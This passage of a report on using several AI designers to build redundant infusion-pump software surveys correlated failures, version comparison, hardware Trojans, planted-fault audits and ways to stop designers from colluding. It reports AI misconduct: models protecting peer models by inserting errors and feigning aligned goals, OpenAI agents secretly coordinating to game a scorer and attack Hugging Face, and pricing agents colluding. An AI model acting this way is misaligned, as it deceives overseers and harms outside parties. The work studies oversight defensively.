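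Extra versions also help more when the organisation compares versions than when it takes a vote. If it picks versions at random from the 48, the chance that every version picked has the circle mistake is 14 percent with two versions, 4.7 percent with three and 1.6 percent with four. Choosing versions deliberately can work better than picking at random. No group that included a Codex version could have been unanimously wrong on these inputs, although nobody could have known beforehand to include one.

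So the pump's four dose calculations are worth comparing even if a third of designers tend to make the same mistake.

### Results from more problems and models

Results from one specification may not hold for others. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 programming contest problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and combined the rest by majority vote.

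A single program solved its problem completely 88 percent of the time on average. Voting raised this to 90 percent with three programs and 91 percent with five. To separate the effect of voting from the quality of the programs, Nogueira and colleagues divided the improvement by what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. The result was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five, so voting gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

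The next table shows how the score for three programs depends on what they have in common.

| What varies | Same for all three programs | Not the same for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models matters most. With five programs from one model, the score fell to 0.24. An organisation that uses one model with different instructions as its four designers should therefore expect little from comparing their versions. The choice of models matters too. The pair whose failures overlapped least, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five.

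The evidence is mixed on whether writing versions in different programming languages makes them more independent. Nogueira and colleagues found a modest benefit, and Ron and colleagues found that shared failures were common across languages, but Almeida and colleagues found large gains from pairing AI programs in C++ and Java. The largest of those gains came from pools in which very few programs still failed, so a single fault could change the figures a great deal. Asking for a second language takes little effort, but it can't replace using a second model.

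Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary ones. This is a concern for a pump because its dangerous moments are likely to involve unusual inputs. Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different failures often had the same cause. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same error, which was to rely on a grid's overall dimensions without checking how its contents were arranged. Two versions that fail on different tests may therefore still result from the same misunderstanding.

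This study used contest problems rather than medical software, and most of the models it tested were small or have since been overtaken. Nogueira and colleagues argue that real projects would show less independence, because contest problems have precise specifications with one correct behaviour. That seems plausible for faults caused by vague requirements, but it is less clear for newer models, which make fewer mistakes of every kind.

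Research on question answering also raises doubt about whether better models will be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers on public tests and found that two models often gave the same answer even when both were wrong. More accurate models shared more of these errors. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where the strongest models had the fewest failures in common with others. These results can both be true because the first study counted identical wrong answers and the second counted failures on the same test. Neither result justifies assuming that the next generation of designers will be more independent than the last.

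*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also reports that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Choosing AI designers from different companies therefore does not guarantee that they are independent, and the organisation should test for shared errors itself.

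*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a recent example of how such overlap weakens a vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, so, as with the circle mistake, a correct answer was usually available when the vote chose a wrong one.

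### Whether imperfect independence is worth the cost

Knight and Leveson's result left open whether several average versions are better than one good one. Hatton (1997) used their data to address this question in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?* According to the abstract of the published article, *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, several versions are more reliable and pay for themselves in the long run, especially where failure is expensive.

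The students' figures show why this is a serious argument. To match a vote among three average versions, a single version would have to fail 19 times less often than the average one. Six of the 27 versions never failed, but all 27 had passed their acceptance tests, so nobody could have picked out those six at the time.

Ron and colleagues say their result supports Hatton's conclusion, but it does so less strongly than his own result. A single agent-built version has to be only three times as reliable as the average to match the vote, and choosing a better model might achieve that. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, no combination of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98 percent of the problems, and the best pair solved 97 percent. An organisation that wants only the most reliable output should therefore find its best designer before it tries building several versions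 and voting. But a single version, even from the best designer, can't be checked for disagreements with another version, which is the main benefit of duplication.

The usual objection to building several versions used to be cost. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) accepts that the gain is real but considers it too small to justify the expense. It cites an analysis by the computer scientist Lui Sha, who found that a team with a fixed budget should almost always spend it on one good version instead of three. AI designers weaken this objection because a second version no longer takes weeks of a programmer's time. The organisation still has to test and compare the versions, and maintain all of them if it runs them together.

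A harder objection to answer comes from the safety engineers Butler and Finelli, who argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the failure rates that life-critical systems need. If a version handles a million random inputs without failing, we can be 95 percent confident only that it fails on fewer than about three inputs in a million. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion would take about three billion inputs without a failure. Testing two versions less thoroughly and multiplying their failure rates does not avoid the problem, because the multiplication assumes the independence that experiments with multiple versions contradict.

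Littlewood, Popov and Strigini agree in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000) that experiments show diverse software to be more reliable "on average", but this doesn't guarantee that a particular system is reliable. A hospital uses one particular pump, and the versions of its software may happen to share a fault. Knight and Leveson advised against relying on N-version programming where lives are at stake until more evidence was available. In June 2026, Thomas suggested in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that several language models may share weaknesses, as people with similar training do. He hoped for more research before anyone claims that the technique is good enough for safety applications.

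Some systems already in use when Knight and Leveson wrote depended less on independence because they didn't use voting. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the crew to fly on and land safely. On Swedish railways, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Neither system had to determine which program was right, and an error could cause harm undetected only if both programs made it at the same time.

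Similarly, a pump could run two dose calculations and, when they differ, sound an alarm and switch to a preset rate. This suits drugs for which a short spell at the preset rate is safe. It offers no protection when both calculations are wrong in the same way, so the manufacturer's safety case should include only the failure rate it has measured for the pair running together.

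## Comparing the versions and choosing one

An organisation that compares versions before shipping one has time to find out why they disagree, whereas a pump that runs two dose calculations has to react to a disagreement within moments. The organisation can then correct the faulty version, or the specification, and release a single design.

### Back-to-back testing

*Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance* (Vouk and McAllister, 1990) describes back-to-back testing, in which every version receives the same inputs and a program compares the outputs of every pair, which makes six pairs for four versions. When any pair differs, engineers search all the versions for faults, even if only one disagrees with the rest, because the search may reveal faults that this input didn't trigger. They correct what they find and repeat the tests until the differences stop or failures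 become rare enough.

Nobody has to work out the right answers beforehand, so the organisation can use a very large number of random inputs. Vouk and McAllister estimate that the method becomes cost-effective once it allows 2 to 10 comparisons for the cost of one ordinary test.

Their formula for the chance that a single test raises a warning can be rearranged as

P(warning) = P(at least one version fails) × (1 − γ),

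where γ is the chance that all versions give the same answer even though at least one has failed. Suppose that at least one of two versions fails on 1 percent of inputs. If failing versions never agree (γ = 0), about 460 random tests give a 99 percent chance of at least one warning. With γ = 0.9 it takes about 4,600 tests, and with γ = 0.99 about 46,000, which a computer can still run easily. With γ = 1, no number of tests is enough.

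How close γ comes to 1 depends on how the versions' faults overlap. Knight (1987) points out in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* that two faults can cause identical failures on some inputs and separate failures on others. The separate failures reveal both faults. In the student programs from his experiment with Leveson, faults that behaved identically on every input were very rare. AI designers may be worse in this respect, since more than half the pairs of faulty versions that Ron and colleagues examined failed on exactly the same inputs.

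Wrong versions are also more likely to agree when the output has only two possible values. If two versions of an alarm subsystem are both wrong about whether to sound the alarm, they must give the same answer. The organisation should also compare the numbers behind each decision, such as the estimated flow and the size of the shortfall. Independent designers may not calculate the same numbers, so the specification should name a few that every version must report.

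The method is also useful after release, when the organisation can run each update against the version it replaces. Vouk and McAllister recommend listing in advance which tests should give new results. An expected change that doesn't appear is also a warning.

### Finding out why versions disagree

A disagreement may come from a faulty version, an ambiguous specification or a legitimate difference. The table gives an invented example of each for the pump.

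| Test | Results | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prescribed rate is 0.5 mL per hour | A, B and D command 0.5, C commands 5 | C's version misreads the decimal point | C's designer corrects it |
| The line blocks while the pump is paused | A and C sound the alarm at once, B and D wait until the infusion resumes | The specification doesn't say whether the alarm works during a pause | The organisation decides, amends the specification and tells every designer |
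| The prescription works out at 33.333... mL per hour | A and B command 33.3, C and D command 33.33 | Both are far inside the 5 percent limit | The organisation sets a tolerance for later comparisons |

To tell these apart, someone has to work out from the specification what the pump should do for that input. A majority vote can be wrong, because in Ron and colleagues' experiment two versions with the same geometry mistake could outvote a correct one. Most of the less common faults in that experiment were easy to settle by checking the specification. One version measured the distance to a line segment where the specification required the distance to an infinite line, and others left out checks on whether a condition applied.

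Ambiguities in the specification can be harder to find. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports tests of twenty versions of one program, which revealed 61 distinct faults. Seven were similar faults shared by several versions. Ordinary testing easily caught most of those seven, but two were difficult to find, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. When a disagreement reveals an ambiguity, the organisation should therefore also check the versions that agreed, since they may share a reading nobody intended.

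When a designer has to correct its version, the organisation should give it the failing input and the relevant requirement, but not another designer's code. Otherwise the versions may gradually become copies of one another.

Voting in a finished product leaves no time for any of this. According to arc42, an online guide to software quality, a voter that finds no majority reports an error or switches to a safe state. The voter must also be simple, since a fault in it can corrupt every decision. Comparing versions in operation can still reveal problems that arise only after release, such as tampering. Vouk and McAllister mention a case at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in which a discrepancy between three accounting programs running in parallel was the first sign of a break-in.

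### What comparison misses

Comparing versions is a good way to catch one designer's mistake or insertion, as long as the organisation tests an input on which the flaw changes one of the outputs it compares. Comparison also exposes gaps in the specification that designers fill differently.

Testing can miss faults that only rare inputs trigger, which is a serious weakness when comparing versions. Knight's report maps where some of the student programs failed, using radar positions between −40 and 40. The researchers mapped the failures from one fault by changing two coordinates in steps of 0.2, but for another they used steps of 0.000001. A designer hiding an insertion could make the failing inputs rarer still. If the insertion responds to only one 32-bit number, a million random tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including it.

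More tests don't help with errors that all versions share, or with properties that nobody measures, such as the contents of the log. Comparing four versions of the dose calculation also doesn't show whether the winner will work with the alarms, so the joint tests are still necessary.

### When correct versions disagree

Versions can disagree even when none has a fault worth correcting. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson describe one cause in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (1989). Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so two correct calculations can give slightly different results. If each version then compares its result with a threshold, this difference can lead to completely different decisions.

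Suppose the pump's alarm must sound when the flow is more than 5 percent below the commanded rate. The commanded rate is 100 mL per hour, and the sensor reads 95.0.

- A's version calculates (100 − 95) / 100. The result is 0.05, so the alarm stays off.
- B's version calculates 1 − 95/100. In standard 64-bit arithmetic the result is 0.05000000000000004, which is more than 0.05, so the alarm sounds.

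The two formulas are the same on paper. Strictly speaking, A's version is right, but no flow sensor is accurate enough for the difference to matter, and either response would be acceptable in a real pump.

The disagreement can then grow. If B's alarm switches the motor to the keep-vein-open rate, the two pumps deliver different amounts for the rest of the test. In a product that uses voting, four working versions could split two against two.

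Adding a tolerance to the threshold only moves the point where the versions can disagree. If both versions sound the alarm above 5.1 percent instead, two results just on either side of 5.1 percent still lead to different decisions. Brilliant and colleagues show that nobody can guarantee consistent results when versions compare numbers calculated with limited precision.

Such disagreements can also waste a lot of reviewers' time. If test readings are spread evenly over the 101 possible values from 90.0 to 100.0, about one in a hundred is exactly 95.0, so 10,000 tests produce about 100 of these harmless disagreements.

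Using whole numbers solves the problem for a simple rule like this one. The specification can require rates as whole numbers of tenths of a millilitre per hour and say that the alarm sounds when 20 × (commanded rate − flow) is greater than the commanded rate. In the example, both sides equal exactly 1,000, so every correct version leaves the alarm off. This method doesn't work if the versions first smooth the readings in different ways.

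Giving every designer the same comparison function does not always make their versions agree. Ron and colleagues gave their agents a function that treats two numbers as equal if they are close relative to their size. The reference program compared an angle with a threshold just below 180 degrees, while some versions compared 360 degrees minus that angle with a threshold just above 180 degrees. Because the numbers differed in size, the function sometimes gave different answers for the two comparisons.

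For most calculations, the practical solution is to compare the underlying numbers first. If two versions calculate almost the same shortfall but reach different decisions, the organisation can record the case as a threshold disagreement. If the shortfalls themselves differ, someone should investigate, because a deliberate delay in the alarm could otherwise be mistaken for a rounding difference. *Dealing with numerical discrepancies*, a guide for projects that run scientific calculations on many different computers, suggests allowing differences of a few percent for some applications, but warns that in others, tiny differences grow unpredictably and make correct and faulty results hard to tell apart.

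### A comparison with one right answer

Comparing versions works best against deliberate insertions when the specification completely determines the output. The best example comes from compilers, which translate human-readable source code into an executable that a computer runs.

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor when it compiles the program that checks passwords. It also recognises its own source code and adds the same attack to any new copy of itself that it compiles. Reviewers can read all the source code without finding anything, because the attack exists only in the executable.

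*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) shows how to expose this attack with a second compiler. In the simplest case, a supplier has used compiler A to compile A's own source code, and a customer wants to check the resulting executable.

1. The customer compiles A's source code with an unrelated compiler, T. The result should behave as A's source code describes, although it will not match A's executable, because T produces different machine instructions.
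2. The customer uses this result to compile A's source code again.
3. The customer compares the new executable with the supplier's, bit for bit.

If A hasn't been tampered with, the compiler from the first step and the supplier's compiler do the same job, so they should turn the same source code into identical files. If A contains Thompson's attack and T doesn't, the attack will be in the supplier's file but not the customer's, so the files will differ. Wheeler demonstrated the method on real compilers, including GCC.

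A mismatch doesn't prove an attack. The compiler might put the current time in its output, for example, or the supplier might have used different settings. Wheeler therefore recommends checking first that A can reproduce its own executable, and found that this check often fails because organisations don't record all the settings they used. A match shows that the executable corresponds to the source code, but someone still has to check the source code for malicious instructions.

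The shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson found are much less of a problem here. Wheeler points out that the compiler's source code is the only input that matters, and that two compilers are extremely unlikely to contain the same self-copying attack by accident. The second compiler can be slow and have few features. Its owner could even keep it private, which would make it very hard for an attacker to prepare for.

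There is no such fixed answer for a pump controller. Two sound controllers may word their alarm messages differently, check the sensor at different moments or recover from a power cut in different ways, so a difference between them may show only that the designers made different choices. The organisation can get closer to Wheeler's situation by specifying more. If it defines every byte of a log entry, for example, a single unexpected byte shows that something is wrong.

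### Comparing circuits from different vendors

Chip makers face a problem closer to the pump's. They buy parts of their circuits from outside vendors, who could include malicious logic, known as a hardware Trojan. *Dynamic FPGA Detection and Protection of Hardware Trojan* (Alanwar, Aboelnaga and colleagues, 2016) explains that the usual check compares a circuit with a trusted copy, but that buyers have no trusted copy of a vendor's design. *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness Assessment for Hardware Assurance* (Hallman, Landoll and colleagues) says that a complete and trusted model could be used to prove that a circuit has no Trojan in its functions, but such models exist only for certain critical designs.

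*Design comparison to identify malicious hardware in external intellectual property* (2011) proposes comparing two circuits that do similar jobs, without assuming that either is safe. The method first rewrites each circuit's outputs as formulas that depend only on its recent inputs. A solver then searches for inputs that make the two circuits' outputs differ.

The solver can cover far more input sequences than testing can. If a circuit receives eight bits at each step and the formulas go back ten steps, there are 2^80 possible sequences, or about 10^24. Nobody could test them all, but a solver can often reason about them together. A rare trigger therefore does little to hide a Trojan if the trigger fits within those ten steps, but a Trojan that waits for a longer sequence can still go undetected. *Assessing and Detecting Malicious Hardware in Integrated Circuits*, a dissertation that develops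 the method, reports accurate detection on several benchmark circuits with known Trojans. *Detection of Hardware Trojans in Third-Party Intellectual Property Using Untrusted Modules* (Reece and Robinson, 2016) continues this work.

An organisation could use a solver in the same way on small, precisely specified pieces of the pump, such as the arithmetic in the dose calculation. Whole controllers are much harder to check this way, because they contain more logic and the solver would also report every legitimate difference.

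Malicious logic can also sit entirely in behaviour that the specification leaves open. Fern (2016), in *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security*, studies Trojans of this kind, with examples in encryption circuits, communication controllers and the connections that carry data between parts of a chip. Most Trojans need a rare trigger to stay hidden during testing, but these don't, because the tests have no expected value to compare with their output.

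Fern looks only for the open choices that could leak information, then uses a solver to check whether they do. In *Design for Assurance*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) use standard verification tools to find the conditions that trigger a Trojan, which also requires no trusted copy. They report that this works for some Trojans in unspecified behaviour too.

### Measuring unconstrained properties

The pump's unconstrained properties need similar treatment, with the advantage that the organisation has four versions to measure.

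1. List the properties. Reviewers can go through the requirements and ask what each leaves open, and each designer can report the decisions it had to make for itself. The list should also cover everything a version can affect, including its log, its timing and its use of memory.
2. Measure each property in every version, under the same conditions.
3. Explain the outliers by reading the code and varying the inputs.
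4. Turn the properties that matter into requirements, add tests for them and run those tests on every version.

The table shows what such measurements might look like for four complete controllers. The values are invented.

| Property | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from a blockage to the alarm | 4 s | 5 s | 4 s | 9 s |
| Time before a silenced alarm sounds again | 120 s | 120 s | 60 s | 120 s |
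| Unused field in each log entry | Zeros | Changing digits | Zeros | Zeros |
| After a power cut | Resumes | Resumes | Resumes | Resumes |

D's alarm may be slow because it averages more readings to avoid false alarms. Clinicians can decide whether nine seconds is acceptable and set a maximum delay. C's shorter silence may well be the better choice, even though three versions differ from it.

The changing digits in B's log need more attention. They could be a harmless error check, leftover data from memory, or disguised patient details. The organisation can run the same test twice, changing only the patient's details. If the digits change too, the field carries information about the patient. If they don't, someone should still trace where the digits come from, because they might carry something else. Either way, requiring the field to contain only zeros prevents it from carrying hidden data.

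The last row has no outlier, so someone looking only for differences would miss it. But resuming automatically could be dangerous if a nurse has disconnected the patient during the power cut. Measuring a property makes someone look at it even when all four designers made the same choice.

Being the odd one out is weak evidence of a problem. Suppose a property has two equally reasonable options and each of four designers picks one at random. Half the time, three versions will agree and the fourth will differ. In a list of 20 such properties, ten on average would have a single outlier, and each designer would be the outlier in two or three of them. The organisation should therefore first investigate the properties that could do the most harm. A designer that is the outlier in eight of the 20 also deserves a closer look.

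It also helps to ask each designer for several versions. If the log in every version from B contains changing digits, the digits are a habit of that designer or a deliberate choice. If they appear in only one version out of five, chance is more likely, though a designer could deliberately insert something only occasionally.

No list is complete, so limits on what each subsystem can read and command remain useful for whatever the list leaves out.

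### Choosing a version

After discarding the versions that failed, suppose the organisation always chooses the one with the highest score. If one designer usually scores highest, that designer will design nearly every product, and the organisation will depend on one designer again. It also can't tell from the scores whether that designer is best in the properties they don't measure.

Suppose a manufacturer develops 100 pumps and asks all four designers for a complete controller each time. All the versions are acceptable, and D's always scores highest.

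| Rule | Pumps with D's version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 100 | The whole range depends on D |
| Random draw | About 25 | Some pumps get a clearly weaker design |
| Rotation | 25 | A designer may work out when its turn is coming |
| Merging the best parts | Parts of up to 100 | The parts may not fit, and whoever merges them gains influence |

The earlier probability model gives a rough estimate of the risk under each rule. Assume that each designer has a 5 percent chance of being bad, that a bad designer puts the same harmful property into everything it builds, and that 30 percent of such properties escape the comparison. If the highest score always wins, there is a 1.5 percent chance that all 100 pumps are affected. With a random draw, the chance that some pumps are affected rises to about 6 percent, but usually only about 25 of them would be. The average is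 1.5 affected pumps under either rule. As with partitioning, a manufacturer that uses the random draw accepts a greater chance of some harm in return for a much smaller chance that the whole range fails at once.

Choosing a version at random also makes it less attractive for a designer to insert a flaw deliberately. The designer would have to risk discovery in every version it submits, but only a quarter of those versions would reach a product. Rotation gives each designer the same share, but a designer that can predict its turn could submit sound versions until then.

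The manufacturer can avoid most of the loss in quality by drawing only among versions that score close to the best. If four versions score 96, 95, 94 and 82, a draw among all of them averages about 92, while a draw among the top three averages 95, one point below the best. The manufacturer should set the margin before it sees the scores and make the draw after the comparison is complete, using a method that no designer can influence. When one version is much safer than the rest, the manufacturer should choose it without a draw and look for better competitors.

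If the versions have different strengths, it is usually safer to choose one and have its designer reproduce the others' strengths than to merge the code. Combining code from separate designers creates the boundary problems that duplication was supposed to avoid, and none of the earlier tests covers the merged version. For example, if C's version handles power cuts best but the draw selects A's, the manufacturer can write C's behaviour into the specification and have A's designer build it.

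Voting during operation can concentrate influence in a similar way. *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, by Kim, Vouk and McAllister, describes a method that uses each version's reliability record to choose the answer most likely to be correct. This makes sense when errors are accidental, but a version with a hidden property could build up an excellent record and then carry extra weight when it misbehaves.

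### Testing the comparison with planted faults

All these choices depend on how many harmful properties escape the comparison. The organisation can estimate this by planting faults itself and counting how many the reviewers find. The idea is old in software testing. Knight's report describes a technique by Harlan Mills that adds random errors to a program to measure how well the testing works. It also describes mutation testing, which makes many small changes to a program and checks whether the tests can distinguish each altered copy from the original.

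For the pump, someone outside the review team adds a known, harmless change to a copy of one version. The change might write a fixed word to the log, or slightly alter the commanded rate for one unusual prescription. The altered copy goes through the normal comparison, and the reviewers don't know which versions contain planted faults. Some rounds should contain none, to expose a team that finds every planted fault only because it reports every version as suspicious.

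Suppose the reviewers find 14 of 20 planted faults. They miss an estimated 30 percent of faults, but with so few planted, the true figure could plausibly be from 12 to 54 percent. If they miss 30 of 100 planted faults, the range narrows to between 21 and 40 percent. Even if they find all 20 of 20, the organisation can be 95 percent confident only that they miss fewer than about 14 percent.

The organisation should keep separate results for different kinds of fault. A team might find nine out of ten arithmetic mistakes but only one in ten changes triggered by a rare sequence of readings, and a combined figure of 50 percent would hide the weakness. The organisation should also sometimes plant the same fault in two or more versions, to see whether reviewers notice when the majority is wrong. Comparing the versions will not reveal a fault planted in all four, so another check would have to detect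 it.

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, especially if one person invents them all. Real faults from earlier projects work better, and the organisation can add them to new versions without telling the reviewers. Faults that a designer inserts deliberately are harder to imitate, because a capable designer might hide one in a way that nobody on the planting team would think of. The measured fraction of these that reviewers miss is therefore best treated as a minimum.

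The organisation must also keep planted faults from reaching patients. It should alter only copies, keep a sealed list of every change and store the original versions where the reviewers can't edit them. The file comparison before release, which also guards against changes by the integrator, would then catch an altered copy.

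## Keeping the designers from coordinating

Duplication and partitioning both assume that the designers work separately. Designers can coordinate by exchanging messages or files, or by each following a plan it expects the others to follow. Much of the literature calls this collusion. Collusion differs from an honest mistake that several designers share, although comparing versions may miss both.

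### What the organisation loses

Under duplication, designers that coordinate can put the same harmful property into every version, so comparing the versions shows no difference. Under partitioning, designers that coordinate can combine their control over separate subsystems. If B and D coordinate, they jointly control half of the pump's subsystems, and B's dose calculation can command too high a rate while D's alarms stay silent.

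The earlier probability model shows how much this matters. The chance that at least one of four designers is bad is 18.5 percent. Let r be the chance that a bad designer, if there is one, gets all the others to adopt its harmful property. The risk under duplication is then

r × 18.5% + (1 − r) × 1.5%.

If r is 1, the risk is 18.5 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single designer. Using four designers then makes the pump less safe, because any one of them can spoil all the versions. The two risks are equal when r is about 0.2. This threshold is almost the same for partitioning when harm requires two bad subsystems.

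Coordination can sometimes succeed without including every designer. If three of four designers coordinate, their versions can outvote the fourth, but the organisation can still catch them if it investigates every disagreement.

### Drexler's case that coordination is fragile

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) asks whether people could safely get answers from AI systems far more capable than themselves without trusting any one of them. A common objection is that systems assigned to check one another would instead cooperate to deceive people. Drexler argues that such cooperation is fragile and depends on conditions people can control. His 2022 revision added limits on communication. The table applies his conditions to the pump.

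| Helps designers coordinate | Hinders them | The four pump designers |
|---|---|---|
| There are few of them | There are many | Four is a small number |
| Partial agreement is enough | One outsider can spoil the plan | Investigating every disagreement helps, but a majority vote doesn't |
| They have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ or their aims conflict | Depends on which models the organisation chooses |
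| Any two can communicate | Information passes only through narrow channels | Easier to arrange under duplication than under partitioning |
| They make repeated decisions and see one another's actions | Each makes a single decision and sees little | A series of 100 pumps gives them repeated rounds |
| They all know these circumstances | They lack this knowledge | The organisation can withhold who builds what |

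Drexler thinks people would often choose the conditions that hinder coordination anyway, because they improve the work. Competing systems propose better answers, and critics find bad ones. Any one critic could also expose a deception. A fixed model that starts each problem without memory of the last has less opportunity to build an understanding with other systems.

Drexler also considers a worst case, in which very capable systems work out from little information that others like them exist and want to cooperate. He argues that they would also work out that some of the other systems, including judges and competitors, are unlike them, and would conclude that deception is too risky.

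Drexler's 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, applies the idea to large projects. Competing AI systems propose plans, and people choose among the plans with advice from other competing systems. Specialised agents then do the work while separate systems monitor it and report to people.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Drexler's answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, objected to the 2022 version. He asks us to imagine twenty systems that are much smarter than people, don't want the outcome people want, and would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. He thinks it is arrogant to expect that people could set up circumstances in which such systems choose betrayal, since they may find a strategy nobody foresaw.

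Yudkowsky thinks the systems may not even need to exchange messages. Each could predict how the others are likely to reason, and cooperate if it expects enough cooperation in return. People couldn't cooperate with the systems this way because they can't predict them well enough. If they could, he argues, they could negotiate with a single system and wouldn't need several.

He accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but doubts that they could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. He also doubts that people can reliably turn systems against each other. Two systems with exactly opposite goals might have a reason to betray each other, but current training methods can't set goals that precisely. He would rather have one system that thinks only about an engineering problem than several that watch one another, because a system has to think about deception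 to watch for it.

Drexler answers that this picture assumes unified minds with lasting goals. He regards intelligence as a capacity to perform tasks, which a system can have without wanting anything beyond the task. Language models, for example, learned much of their broad knowledge by predicting text. Systems with limited time and resources could still excel at engineering design, and people could use them to build defences before stronger systems arrive.

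Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so, as he points out, an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. But an organisation needs to know whether its own arrangement works. Drexler accepts that copies of one model may support each other's deceptive answers, and says that people should count several copies as a single source for some purposes.

### How far the premises fit present designers

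Yudkowsky's argument applies only if the systems care about something beyond their assigned task, all gain from a joint plan, and can predict one another well enough to carry it out. The last condition seems doubtful for current AI designers from different companies. In experiments by Khatua and colleagues, pairs of coding agents often failed to keep their promises to each other, even though they could exchange messages. Coordinating a new, complicated plan without messages should be much harder, though newer models may do better.

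Some evidence supports the premise about goals. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model it tested sometimes acted to protect another model, although nobody had assigned it that goal. Some introduced errors into their answers or pretended to share their developers' aims. The models came from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might be generally averse to harming other agents, or might be imitating patterns in human data.

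These results come from test scenarios and don't show that the models have lasting goals, but they weaken Drexler's argument that a critic will expose a deceptive system, because the critic may protect it instead. Fortune reports that the behaviour was more common when models knew that other models were present. An organisation that uses an AI reviewer should therefore not tell it which model built a version or what will happen to that model if the version fails.

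Drexler's argument depends on the conditions that hinder coordination holding in practice. They are easier to maintain for a system that answers one question than for a coding agent that works for hours, keeps notes and uses online tools. Designers with limited tasks can also have a common interest. All four pump designers have to pass the same acceptance tests, so they could all benefit from learning how the tests work, even if none of them has any goal beyond passing.

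### The OpenAI agents in July 2026

A common interest of this kind led to large-scale coordination in an OpenAI evaluation of hacking skills. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

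Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they shared an interest in getting the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. They divided up the work and recruited newcomers. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers".

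The incident doesn't settle the dispute. The agents' shared aim was to pass a test, so they needed neither lasting goals nor superhuman intelligence to coordinate. But most of the conditions that Drexler says make coordination easier were present. About 95 percent of the agents ran the same model, and they could communicate freely and see one another's results. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Four designers from different companies would have less in common.

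The large number of agents gave little protection here, because the group didn't need everyone's agreement. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent soon joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board.

An organisation that wants to keep its designers isolated from one another has to test the separation and keep checking it while they work.

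### Experiments on coordination between models

Markets are convenient for studying coordination without messages, because sellers can all profit by keeping prices high. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four language models act as competing sellers for 200 rounds. The models couldn't communicate, but each saw all four prices from the previous 20 rounds. Lee instructed them to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning coordination.

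Lee measured profits on a scale from the competitive level (0 percent) to the monopoly level (100 percent). In markets with four copies of one model, profits reached 79 percent for Claude, 72 percent for Gemini and 24 percent for DeepSeek. Copies of GPT gained nothing because their prices drifted above the price that maximizes a monopoly's profit.

Taken together, the markets that mixed developers did not differ significantly in collusion from the markets with copies of one model. Only the market with one model from each of the four developers was significantly less collusive than the average same-model market. That is encouraging for an organisation with four designers, but Lee used the developers' cheapest models with minimal reasoning, and stronger models may behave differently.

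Sellers in this experiment could learn from one another's prices for 200 rounds. Pump designers could learn from one another in a similar way if the manufacturer showed every designer all the versions and scores after each of its 100 pumps. The manufacturer can avoid this by telling each designer only about faults in that designer's own version.

Telling models not to coordinate seems to have little effect. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested this in markets where sellers choose how much to produce, and rated the severity of collusion in tiers. The median tier was 3.5 without rules. It fell to 3.0 when the instructions prohibited collusion, and to 2.0 when an outside system issued warnings, fines and suspensions. Enforcement helped much more than the instruction, but the system still issued at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs with enforcement. Lee reports that in this experiment,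 pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

Fines work in a simulated market because the agents are trying to earn money. A coding agent may not be trying to keep its contract, so a manufacturer can't assume that the threat of losing it would deter the agent from coordinating. The effect of limiting what designers can exchange doesn't depend on their goals.

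*Colosseum* (2026) gave two agents in a larger group a private channel without asking them to collude. In 58 percent of the models tested, the pair gained some advantage compared with a group that used only a public channel. But any gain above zero counted, so random variation alone could have produced one in about half the models.

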